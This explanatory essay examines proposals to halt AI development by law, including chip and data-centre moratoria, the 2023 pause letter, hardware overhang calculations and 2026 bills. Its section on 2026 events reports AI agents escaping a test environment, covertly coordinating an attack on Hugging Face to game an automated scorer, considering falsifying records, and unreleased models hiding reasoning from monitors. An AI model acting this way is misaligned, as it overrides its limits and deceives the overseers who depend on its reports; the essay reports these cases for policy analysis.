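# Proposals to Halt AI Chip Development and Advanced Robotics by Law, and Whether They Could Work

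## What would be halted, and the case for halting it

A legal halt to AI development is a law or treaty that forbids some of the work that makes artificial intelligence more powerful. It can be temporary, as a pause or moratorium, or a ban with no end date. Most proposals aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though each bill or treaty draft defines it differently. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have put the idea into a bill, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, have drafted an international agreement. Supporters disagree about what the law should cover. It could forbid the largest computations, or extend to the chips that perform them and the research behind both. It could also cover advanced robots, meaning machines that sense, decide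 and act physically with little human direction.

### AI chips and the sources of AI progress

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer a question or write code. Both consist largely of simple operations, repeated an enormous number of times on numbers that do not depend on one another. The central processor in a laptop or phone is better suited to working through varied instructions one after another. According to *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, designers make AI chips perform many calculations in parallel, let them use less precise numbers (which need fewer transistors), speed up their access to memory and write programming languages to suit them. The resulting chips were tens to thousands of times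 more efficient at AI work than general-purpose processors. A thousandfold advantage equals about 26 years of ordinary improvement in those processors.

Few people will ever handle a data-centre AI chip. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip in 2025, cost around $30,000, drew about as much power as an American home and needed a data centre's cooling, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Newer chips are much faster. Nvidia's Rubin performs 50 million billion low-precision operations a second, five times as many as the previous generation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026). Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents.

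AI chips are hard to separate cleanly from other chips. CSET's definition includes an AI core that shares a chip with other components, and many phones contain such a core. A law that halted "AI chips" without setting a performance threshold could therefore block many phones too.

Chips matter because they supply compute, the computing capacity available or used to train and run AI. Researchers measure the compute used in a training run by counting arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023.

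Better algorithms and better data also drive progress, because they let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts all of this into one formula:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

The essay's best guess is that efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Multiplying the two central estimates gives growth in effective compute of about fiftyfold a year. On these numbers, a law that only froze the size of training runs would leave the tenfold annual growth in efficiency in place.

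That may overstate what software can do alone, since some improvements help mainly in large training runs. In one experiment the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale, and 26 times as efficient when the run was thirty times larger. If most improvements depend on scale like this, a freeze on compute would also slow software progress.

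People also disagree about what the software gains consist of. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that a large fraction of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, shows how much data can do. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. If Beren is right, a ban on new algorithms would leave the more productive part of the work, improving training data, legal.

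### Use, production, research and trade

A stop on use limits what people may do with chips they already have, usually by capping training. Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, proposes a hard limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute behind any model's output, plus a limit on the speed at which a model runs. Smaller runs would remain legal. Nvidia rates a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips at 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second in one common training format. At half that speed, the centre would reach Aguirre's compute limit in about 33 days.

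A production ban would forbid fabs, the factories that make computer chips, from making new AI chips, and it might also forbid engineers from designing better ones. Chips already in data centres would keep working, and there are many of them. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equivalent to about 1.5 million H100 chips. The computing capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so each year of delay adds many more chips that a production ban would not affect.

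A halt to research outlaws certain experiments or publications, and it directly restricts work on algorithms, which caps and production bans do not cover. A halt to trade forbids exporting listed goods, software or knowledge without a licence.

Governments already restrict the chip trade, but these restrictions do not amount to a halt, and the American ones do not slow AI at home. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that American law controls exports that could add to another country's military potential, and that the Commerce Department decides on licences according to the item and its destination. In January 2026 the department replaced its presumption of refusal for Nvidia's H200 chips bound for China with case-by-case review. President Trump added a 25% import tariff on such chips, but exempted those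 meant for American data centres, research and start-ups.

Many supporters of tighter export controls want American AI to advance faster, whereas a halt would keep chips from American buyers too. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that each chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies and allies. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) reported similar testimony from Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, who compared such sales to selling the Soviets rockets during the moon race.

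The same legal tools could still serve both purposes. Trade controls now cover chipmaking equipment, remote cloud services and, since 2026, foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes going further by requiring an export licence to publish certain AI research.

### The argument for a halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), gives the fullest statement of the case. The basic steps of the argument are as follows.

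1. Nobody can reliably align AI much stronger than today's (make it pursue the goals its makers intend), or control it if alignment fails.
2. Nobody knows how strong AI must become before such a failure is beyond repair.
3. No company or country can stop alone, because its rivals would carry on.
4. Therefore the law must stop all of them, and must do so well short of the danger.

The claim about alignment rests on how developers make these systems. A model's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, which are set by automated training rather than written by hand. Nobody can tell from the weights why a model did what it did or what it will do in a new situation. Scher and colleagues add that developers have not solved far easier problems. Users can still talk models into forbidden outputs, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie about it. This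 is good evidence that present methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence that they will stay so, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend the point.

The argument depends on the fact that nobody knows how large a training run must be to become dangerous. If someone did, a law could ban runs of that size or larger and allow smaller ones. Because nobody does, Scher and colleagues choose a cautious limit, below the scale of several models already in use. *If Anyone Builds It* concludes more bluntly that preventing superintelligence amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely. Someone who believed that tests could detect dangerous abilities in time would not need such broad restrictions.

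The claim about rivals has the widest support, including inside the companies. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* makes clear, though campaigners for a halt sometimes leave this out.

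Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs each rank the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as racing alone, both stopping, both racing, and stopping alone. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other lab does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had stopped. A legal penalty changes this if it outweighs what a lab gains by racing.

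The ranking can change, though. A lab convinced that the winner would lose control of what it built would see nothing to gain from winning. It would stop willingly if it could be sure that the others had stopped too, so it would need the law more for assurance than for punishment. If Anyone Builds It counts on this change of mind among governments, which are unlikely to run secret projects they regard as suicidal. For now the fear of falling behind is strong. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. They therefore insist on a global agreement.

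Even if all of this is true, it supports a halt only if the possible loss from continuing is greater than the loss from stopping. Scher and colleagues say many experts estimate the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that societies take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. The comparison is fair but limited, because engineers can base a reactor's accident rate on tested components and past failures, while the 10% is a collection of personal judgements.

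Other reasons to want a halt don't depend on believing in superintelligence. Rapid automation could put large numbers of people out of work. Criminals or terrorists could use AI for cyberattacks or to design biological weapons, and falling compute requirements would let more of them train capable models themselves. A government or company could use it for surveillance and propaganda on a scale that leaves nobody able to oppose it. Scher and colleagues list all of these and accept that humanity would probably survive them.

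These harms make a less complete case for a halt, because each has narrower remedies: income support for displaced workers, controls on access to dangerous models, and limits on state surveillance. Concentrated power is also an awkward reason for a halt, since a body able to inspect the world's data centres would itself hold a good deal of power. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would open some paths to authoritarian abuse, but they think it would open fewer than the present course does.

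### Why supporters aim at hardware, and what robots add

Aguirre points out that chips are physical objects that officials can count, whereas anyone can copy software at almost no cost, send it across a border and alter it in a moment. A leading AI company needs vast numbers of chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a small city. Only a handful of firms can make them, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Inspectors could watch these sites far more easily than they could watch every programmer. If Anyone Builds It also predicts little effect on ordinary consumers, because phones and laptops do not need data-centre chips.

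How long the advantage lasts depends on how fast software efficiency improves. *If Anyone Builds It* judges that states can find every relevant data centre so long as a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips to train. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a developer could match that model three years later with about 100 chips, few enough to fit in a small room. If efficiency only doubled each year, the developer would still need 12,500, too many for such a room. Epoch AI regards both rates as plausible. *Keep the Future Human* admits that limits on compute may have to fall over time or may stop mattering. Supporters of hardware limits therefore tend to want restrictions on research too.

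Robots raise different worries. An AI model in a data centre can write code, move money or persuade someone to run an errand, but it still depends on people to repair the power lines, operate the fabs and drive the lorries, which is a safeguard of sorts. Large numbers of capable humanoid robots and driverless vehicles would weaken that safeguard by letting AI act in the physical world without human help. They would also extend the problem of job loss from offices to warehouses, building sites and care homes.

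Neither concern depends on superintelligence, so a legislature could restrict robots to protect manual workers without restricting chatbots. People can also support an AI halt without supporting a robot ban. Aguirre, for example, would leave self-driving cars, which are autonomous but can do only one thing, under existing regulations.

### The events of 2026

Until July 2026, supporters of a halt had to argue mostly from theory and laboratory tests. They gained a real case that month, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had got out of a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident.

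*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had mistakenly been given unsolvable tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical, but they took part because they expected it to help the group. At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators studied showed clear interest in falsifying those records. When they gave a reason, it was to fool the scorer, not the humans.

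This incident shows that a leading company failed to contain models it was testing, and that the models broke rules they understood, together and on a large scale. It does not show AI seeking power or survival; the agents were trying to get a passing mark. Supporters of a halt will answer that a stronger system pursuing a passing mark could do much more damage. That is a reasonable inference, but the incident does not establish it.

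The inquiry also had limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter complained that the investigators lacked access to the model behind most of the activity and relied on AI to read the transcripts.

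Anthropic and Meta reported escapes similar to the break-in during internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), and the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. These included attempts to create false identities online and to slip malicious code into a public software project.

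Some people who work in AI have also warned about its dangers. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, publicly agreed with him. Another insider told Fortune (2026) that researchers have only methods that "nudge" AI towards better behaviour.

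*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, gave the widest account. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models, far more powerful than the public ones, that had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. According to the sources, some of the models had hidden their reasoning or given the humans monitoring them a cover story, and many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. Some sources wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether, while others thought the problem could be fixed.

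OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. The article's sources have seen systems that outsiders cannot examine, so their alarm is worth taking seriously but hard to check. Most of the sources are anonymous, and the article gives no test results.

Politicians have drawn different lessons from the year's events. Casar said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. In a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the incidents a warning shot and urged the companies to work together on pacing, which falls well short of a ban.

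### The sceptics' reply

Some sceptics doubt the warnings themselves. Companies that call their products dangerously powerful may be advertising them, or inviting rules that only large firms can afford to follow. The companies' conduct gives some grounds for this suspicion. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* pointed out that in June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published warnings about the pace of AI, released their most powerful models yet and filed to go public, all within a fortnight. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), who signed the July statement, answers that every signatory he knows is sincere. He is probably right about them, but sincere people can still make wrong forecasts, and commercial pressure would lead even people who believed the warnings to act the same way.

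A more substantial objection is that the catastrophe remains speculative. It would happen only if AI came to far exceed human ability, alignment failed at that level, and nobody could correct the failure. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of researchers from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at everything, so most gave a lower chance. Epoch AI considers it plausible but uncertain that AI will rapidly improve itself once it can do AI research, because software progress may stall without ever larger training runs. Supporters of a halt, however, need to show only a serious chance of disaster, and the events of 2026 make it harder to dismiss failures of control as hypothetical.

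Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, regards the present fears as a distraction and no reason for new regulation. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports him as saying that labs with unsafe models would have to shut down and that the civil and criminal liability for any damage would be enormous. But liability suits harms that leave a victim to sue and a defendant able to pay, so it would be of little use against a harm that killed everyone.

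Regulating the uses of AI falls between Huang's position and a halt. The law leaves development alone and sets conditions on what people do with AI, such as who may have a model that can find security flaws, or what must be proven about a medical system before a hospital relies on it. This keeps the benefits of AI and lets regulators act on harms they can observe.

Its weakness is timing. Rules that apply only once customers have access would have come too late when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because the attack happened during a test and one of the models involved was for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

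Rules on testing, security and containment could close that gap without stopping development. Anthropic made a similar argument in August, when it said that its most capable models needed no pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Aguirre would combine strict liability and tiered licences with his limits on compute. Scher and colleagues reject licensing as a substitute for a halt because regulators know no better than developers how to align a superintelligence. Their objection is strong for systems far beyond today's. For the next generation of models, its strength depends on whether containment can work, and the insiders who spoke to Mills disagree about that.

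## The 2023 pause letter and the problem of improving hardware

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest public model, earlier that month. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

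The labs would use the pause to write shared safety protocols with independent experts, and outside auditors would check that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers set up new regulators, liability rules and public funding for safety research.

The letter asked for a narrow pause. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that companies could keep selling products already on the market and that most AI research could continue. Chipmakers could keep producing and improving AI chips, and cloud companies could keep installing them. The letter did not mention robots, and its only request about hardware was that regulators track large pools of computing capacity.

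The letter also left open exactly where the line lay and how the pause would end. The Future of Life Institute suggested using the total compute in a training run to measure how powerful a model is, but it proposed no number. It admitted that the reforms would take longer than six months and hoped that a pause would build the political will for them. Nobody gave a reason to expect that the labs would meet the standard of safety beyond a reasonable doubt within six months.

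### Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, refused to sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which TIME published on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little. He reasoned that researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long.

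A halt lasting 30 years needs much stronger enforcement than one lasting six months. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down every large cluster of GPUs (graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip), track every GPU sold, and cap the compute anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. They would also have to be willing to use airstrikes to destroy a "rogue datacenter" in a country outside the agreement, even at some risk of nuclear war.

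The airstrikes drew much of the criticism. In a forum discussion of the article, one reader pointed out that Israel had bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. The reply is correct, so these precedents are a poor guide to a confrontation with China.

Yudkowsky's attention to hardware has mattered more for later proposals. Under the letter's pause, a few companies would have kept all the equipment they needed to break it, whereas closing the clusters would take that equipment out of use. Yet even Yudkowsky did not ask fabs to stop making chips. His falling cap would limit how much computing developers could legally do, but as chips got cheaper, secretly exceeding the cap would become easier every year.

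### The objections of 2023

In Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, John Villasenor argued that it was unclear whether the American government could order a pause, and that it could not enforce one. No federal or state agency had clear authority to issue a moratorium. Congress has broad power over commerce, but a company could argue that the First Amendment, which protects the receipt of information, gives it a right to train models on lawfully collected data. No court had tested that argument, and Villasenor expected a challenge as soon as any moratorium passed.

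He based his argument about enforcement on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Uranium and centrifuges are hard to obtain and work with, and have very few other uses, so an inspector who finds them learns a lot. AI needs data and computing power, which are easy to obtain and have an almost unlimited number of legal uses. The government would therefore have to ask companies and universities to certify their own compliance, without a reliable list of whom to ask. It would almost never catch a violation unless a whistleblower came forward.

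Part of this comparison is too pessimistic. Computing power in general is easy to obtain, but tens of thousands of advanced AI chips in one place are not. The Future of Life Institute was right that only a very small group of developers could train models more powerful than GPT-4, and regulators could easily have identified them. The point about legal uses is much stronger. The same chips can answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model, so an inspector who finds a large data centre still does not know which they are being used for.

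*Stop the AI Pause* (2023), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a pause might delay medical advances and cheaper energy and would help rivals such as China. Its three writers had served on a US Chamber of Commerce commission on AI, where doctors at the Cleveland Clinic described using AI to detect strokes, heart attacks and cancers early. The paper also argued that existing laws on consumer protection, civil rights and defective products could deal with most of the harms. The medical examples are weak evidence against the pause letter, since it would have left existing systems and smaller models alone. The point about rivals applies to any halt that one country adopts by itself.

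The most useful criticism came from people who agreed that AI might destroy humanity. In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a written debate among them. According to *Pause For Thought*, blogger Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, the organisers could not find anyone to defend the simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people thought the labs would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run, so the pause would not stop anything.

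Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, opposed any pause, arguing that safety researchers learn most from advanced models and that a ban would push the least careful developers into secrecy or abroad. In the comments on her *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), she added that she would oppose even a successful global pause, because the government enforcing it might become a permanent tyranny.

Matthew Barnett worried that a pause might never end. Governments had turned temporary moratoria on open-air nuclear tests and on some genetic engineering into lasting bans, and American regulators had stopped nearly all construction of nuclear plants for decades without formally forbidding it. By contrast, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wanted a long pause. His *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023) called for one under a multilateral agreement, because researchers had little idea how to make smarter-than-human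 AI safe.

David Manheim, whose essay Bensinger was answering, wanted a regulator similar to the US Food and Drug Administration that would approve small systems quickly and test the most advanced ones for dangerous abilities. The pause would last until the regulator was ready. When another participant argued that the spread of nuclear weapons showed that a pause was impossible, Manheim replied that arms treaties had slowed that spread and that bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning had worked. He later conceded that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued, but Barnett persuaded him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He concluded that the participants differed mainly in their predictions and hardly at all in their values.

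Astral Codex Ten also describes a "surgical" pause, which would start just before AI became dangerous and last slightly less time than the leader's advantage over its nearest rival. If China were two years behind, the West would pause for just under two years. This would give safety researchers time when they most needed it, with the best models available to study. But the plan depends on knowing when danger is near and how large the lead is, and nobody knows either with confidence.

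### How a pause builds up a hardware overhang

Several people in the debate also objected that a pause stops developers from training larger models but does not stop chips from improving, so developers can use all the improvement at once when the pause ends. This unused capacity is called a hardware overhang, and critics have raised it as an objection to every pause proposal since. They fear the sudden jump in capability it might allow, because gradual progress gives people time to find and fix faults in weaker systems before they face stronger ones.

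The basic calculation is short. Suppose the computing performance that a dollar buys grows by a factor of *g* each year. After a pause of *T* years, a lab with the same budget can afford more compute by a factor of:

*g*^*T*

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates *g* using data on 24 AI chips sold between early 2023 and the end of 2025. For each quarter, it divides the combined performance of the chips sold by inflation-adjusted spending on them. This yields the 49% annual growth mentioned earlier, so *g* is 1.49, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.36 to 1.66.

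| Annual growth in performance per dollar | After six months | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 36% (low estimate) | × 1.17 | × 4.7 |
| 49% (central estimate) | × 1.22 | × 7.3 |
| 66% (high estimate) | × 1.29 | × 12.6 |

On the central estimate, a lab that pauses for six months can then afford a training run 22% larger than before. After a five-year pause, it can afford a run more than seven times as large.

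The pace of improvement varied widely around these averages. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over six months, the computing performance a lab could buy with the same budget would have grown by about 3% in the slow period and about 41% in the fast one. The pause the letter requested would have fallen in the slow period, so cheaper chips would have produced almost no overhang. These figures use the maximum speeds in manufacturers' specifications, and speeds in real workloads can differ substantially.

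Training compute usually grows fivefold a year. At that pace, developers would achieve the 22% increase in about six weeks and the five-year, 7.3-fold increase in about 15 months. Cheaper chips alone would therefore make up only about a quarter of the time lost to a pause.

Most of the normal growth comes from spending, since Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training runs has risen 3.5-fold a year. A large overhang would therefore require more than better chips. Companies might save money for an enormous run on the day the pause ended, or fill data centres with chips for other purposes. If sales of computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers would sell nearly 100 times as much each quarter after five years.

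Algorithms would probably improve too. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, training would become about 180 times as efficient in five years. Combined with cheaper chips, this would make the same budget go about 1,300 times as far. This assumes that the pause would not slow research on algorithms, which is doubtful.

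Some estimates are much larger. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculated that a three-year pause would allow a 32,000-fold jump. He multiplied a 64-fold gain from chips by a 64-fold gain from algorithms and an eightfold rise in spending. His figure for chips assumes that performance per dollar quadruples every year. At Epoch AI's rate, it would rise 3.3-fold in three years, which alone cuts the total to about 1,700-fold.

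### Whether a jump would follow

There is little historical evidence that technologies leap forward after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023) describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped progress and better inputs then allowed it to catch up. The search found no good example.

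The closest example of overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and hardly resumed until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not get them easily until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds then rose very quickly for two years, though they did not quite return to the old trend. In a LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, the author accepted that something similar might have happened to the US navy between the world wars, but not to the navies of the other great powers.

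This evidence should lower confidence in a jump, but it cannot rule one out. A reader of AI Impacts suggested that most technologies are held back by research into the technology itself, while AI may be held back by compute, which keeps getting cheaper. The speed record, the one case where rapid growth followed, fits that suggestion because faster cars depended heavily on better engines. There are also few examples of governments banning a technology and later lifting the ban completely. The search considered America's prohibition of alcohol but found no suitable data on production costs.

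AI Impacts thinks the rarity of complete reversals is part of the explanation. For example, American scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the ban a year later with strict guidelines. If an AI pause ended the same way, developers could not use all their new capacity at once. Supporters of a pause can find this reassuring only if they accept Barnett's point that a temporary halt may become permanent.

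A pause might also slow the improvement of chips. Racing cars make up a negligible share of the market for jet engines, so a halt to record attempts had no effect on engine research. AI companies, by contrast, are among the chip industry's most important customers. *Against argument from overhang risk* predicts that a pause would reduce spending on chip research, new production capacity and data centres, and draw fewer people into the field. Kumar (2025), in a commentary for Fortune, goes further, writing that the whole chip sector may be in jeopardy if AI does not grow.

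Commenters on *Against argument from overhang risk* disagreed. They said that Nvidia also sells graphics cards for games, that companies would keep buying chips to run the models they already had, and that existing commitments would keep research going for some years. The 2026 chip shortage supports their view. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as saying that his company keeps finding profitable uses for more compute than it has built, especially in its core business. The chief executive of TSMC has said that new data centres are short of chips, not power. With chips this scarce, other buyers would probably take most of those freed by a six-month training pause.

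A five-year halt would slow chip progress, because companies and investors buy chips partly in the hope of training better models, but nobody knows by how much. If the annual gain fell by half, from 49% to 24.5%, a fixed budget would buy three times as much compute after five years, compared with 7.3 times at the present rate.

Continued demand would also make any jump more sudden. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. If companies had stopped building during the pause, they would need years to build data centres for the better chips. But if they had kept building to run existing models, they could switch the new data centres to training as soon as the law allowed. The overhang is therefore most dangerous after a long pause that restricts training but lets the rest of the AI business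 grow.

Even then, a jump would not prove that the pause was a mistake. *Against argument from overhang risk* points out that a pause still gains time if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended. A jump does extra harm only if developers then pass through the dangerous stage faster than they would have without a pause.

### Whether halting chips would solve it

If improving chips cause the overhang, an obvious response is to stop improving them. If performance per dollar does not grow, *g* is 1, and *g*^*T* stays at 1 however long the pause lasts. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a LessWrong essay from early 2026, argues that only a halt to hardware can work, because chips are the one physical choke point in the AI supply chain. A commenter on the earlier LessWrong essay preferred to delay new chip factories, reasoning that the industry could not make up five lost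 years of construction as quickly as programmers could catch up on software.

A chip halt would answer the objection about price-performance, but chips already sold would remain and algorithms could keep improving. Carlsmith calculates that if algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would match that leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects progress to be slower during a pause, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again.

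Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that a large group of countries could use compute controls to prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, and possibly much longer. Alexander's 2023 estimate of the possible delay was longer. A forecasting tool he used predicted transformative AI in 2040, and the latest date he could get by restricting developers' compute was 2070.

Lifting the pause in stages is a less drastic way to prevent a jump. Carlsmith warns against imagining one long pause followed by a return to the race. He would prefer standards that apply at every new level of ability, so that developers move up only when they have shown that the next step is safe. A law could raise a compute limit in the same way. Belrose doubted that governments would have the patience for this, because political pressure to lift the pause quickly would grow as other countries caught up. Writing a schedule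 into the original law would make that pressure easier to resist, although a later legislature could repeal it.

The case for adding a chip halt is therefore stronger the longer the pause lasts. It would have made little sense with the letter's six-month pause, because chips would have improved enough to create only a small overhang, and the industry could hardly have changed course in that time. A halt on the scale Yudkowsky proposed is different, because decades of improvement would put forbidden amounts of compute within reach of far more people.

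### What became of the letter

The pause never happened. The letter drew attention to the idea, and the Future of Life Institute reported within days that UNESCO had called on governments to adopt a global ethical framework for AI. But *Debate series*, the announcement of the September debate, already described the letter as unlikely to stop development. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs now use several hundred times as much compute as those in March 2023.

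Some signatories now want much more than a six-month pause. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, now supports the fixed limits on compute described earlier and opposes building AI that combines generality, autonomy and high ability. Nate Soares of MIRI, another signatory, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky in 2025. Aguirre's and Soares's later proposals suggest that both came to see a short, voluntary pause as inadequate, as Yudkowsky argued at the time.

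Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes a position between the letter and its critics. He supports "building the brakes", so that governments can slow AI if the evidence requires it, and thinks even a limited delay could be valuable. He also says a pause could do harm, for example by creating an overhang, concentrating power or helping authoritarian states.

Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* (2026) updates the critics' hardware argument. It argues that there is little or no overhang today because AI developers already use about as much compute as they can get. Shortages of chips and data centres hold progress to a manageable speed, which Leicht counts among the reasons to be wary of dramatic intervention. A training pause could create an overhang where there is little or none now. But if compute is what currently limits AI, restricting it would also have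 more effect now than after a large surplus had built up.

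## Bills to halt advanced AI in the United States and Britain

The 2023 letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if AI labs would not pause voluntarily. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders quoted that request in a bill against new AI data centres. In September of that year he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader bill to ban superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill with the same aim. None of the three bills has become law.

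### A moratorium on new data centres

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is promoting it with him. The bill would ban anyone from starting or continuing to build an AI data centre, or upgrading an existing one, from the day it became law.

The bill covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts that either cools its hardware with liquid or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. At Nvidia's figure of 40,000 Rubin chips per 100 megawatts, a 20-megawatt site could run about 8,000 of them. Because the second test depends only on power and cooling, it could also cover a large supercomputer used for physics simulations.

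The bill would freeze the country's supply of compute, but companies could still train models in their existing data centres and work on better algorithms.

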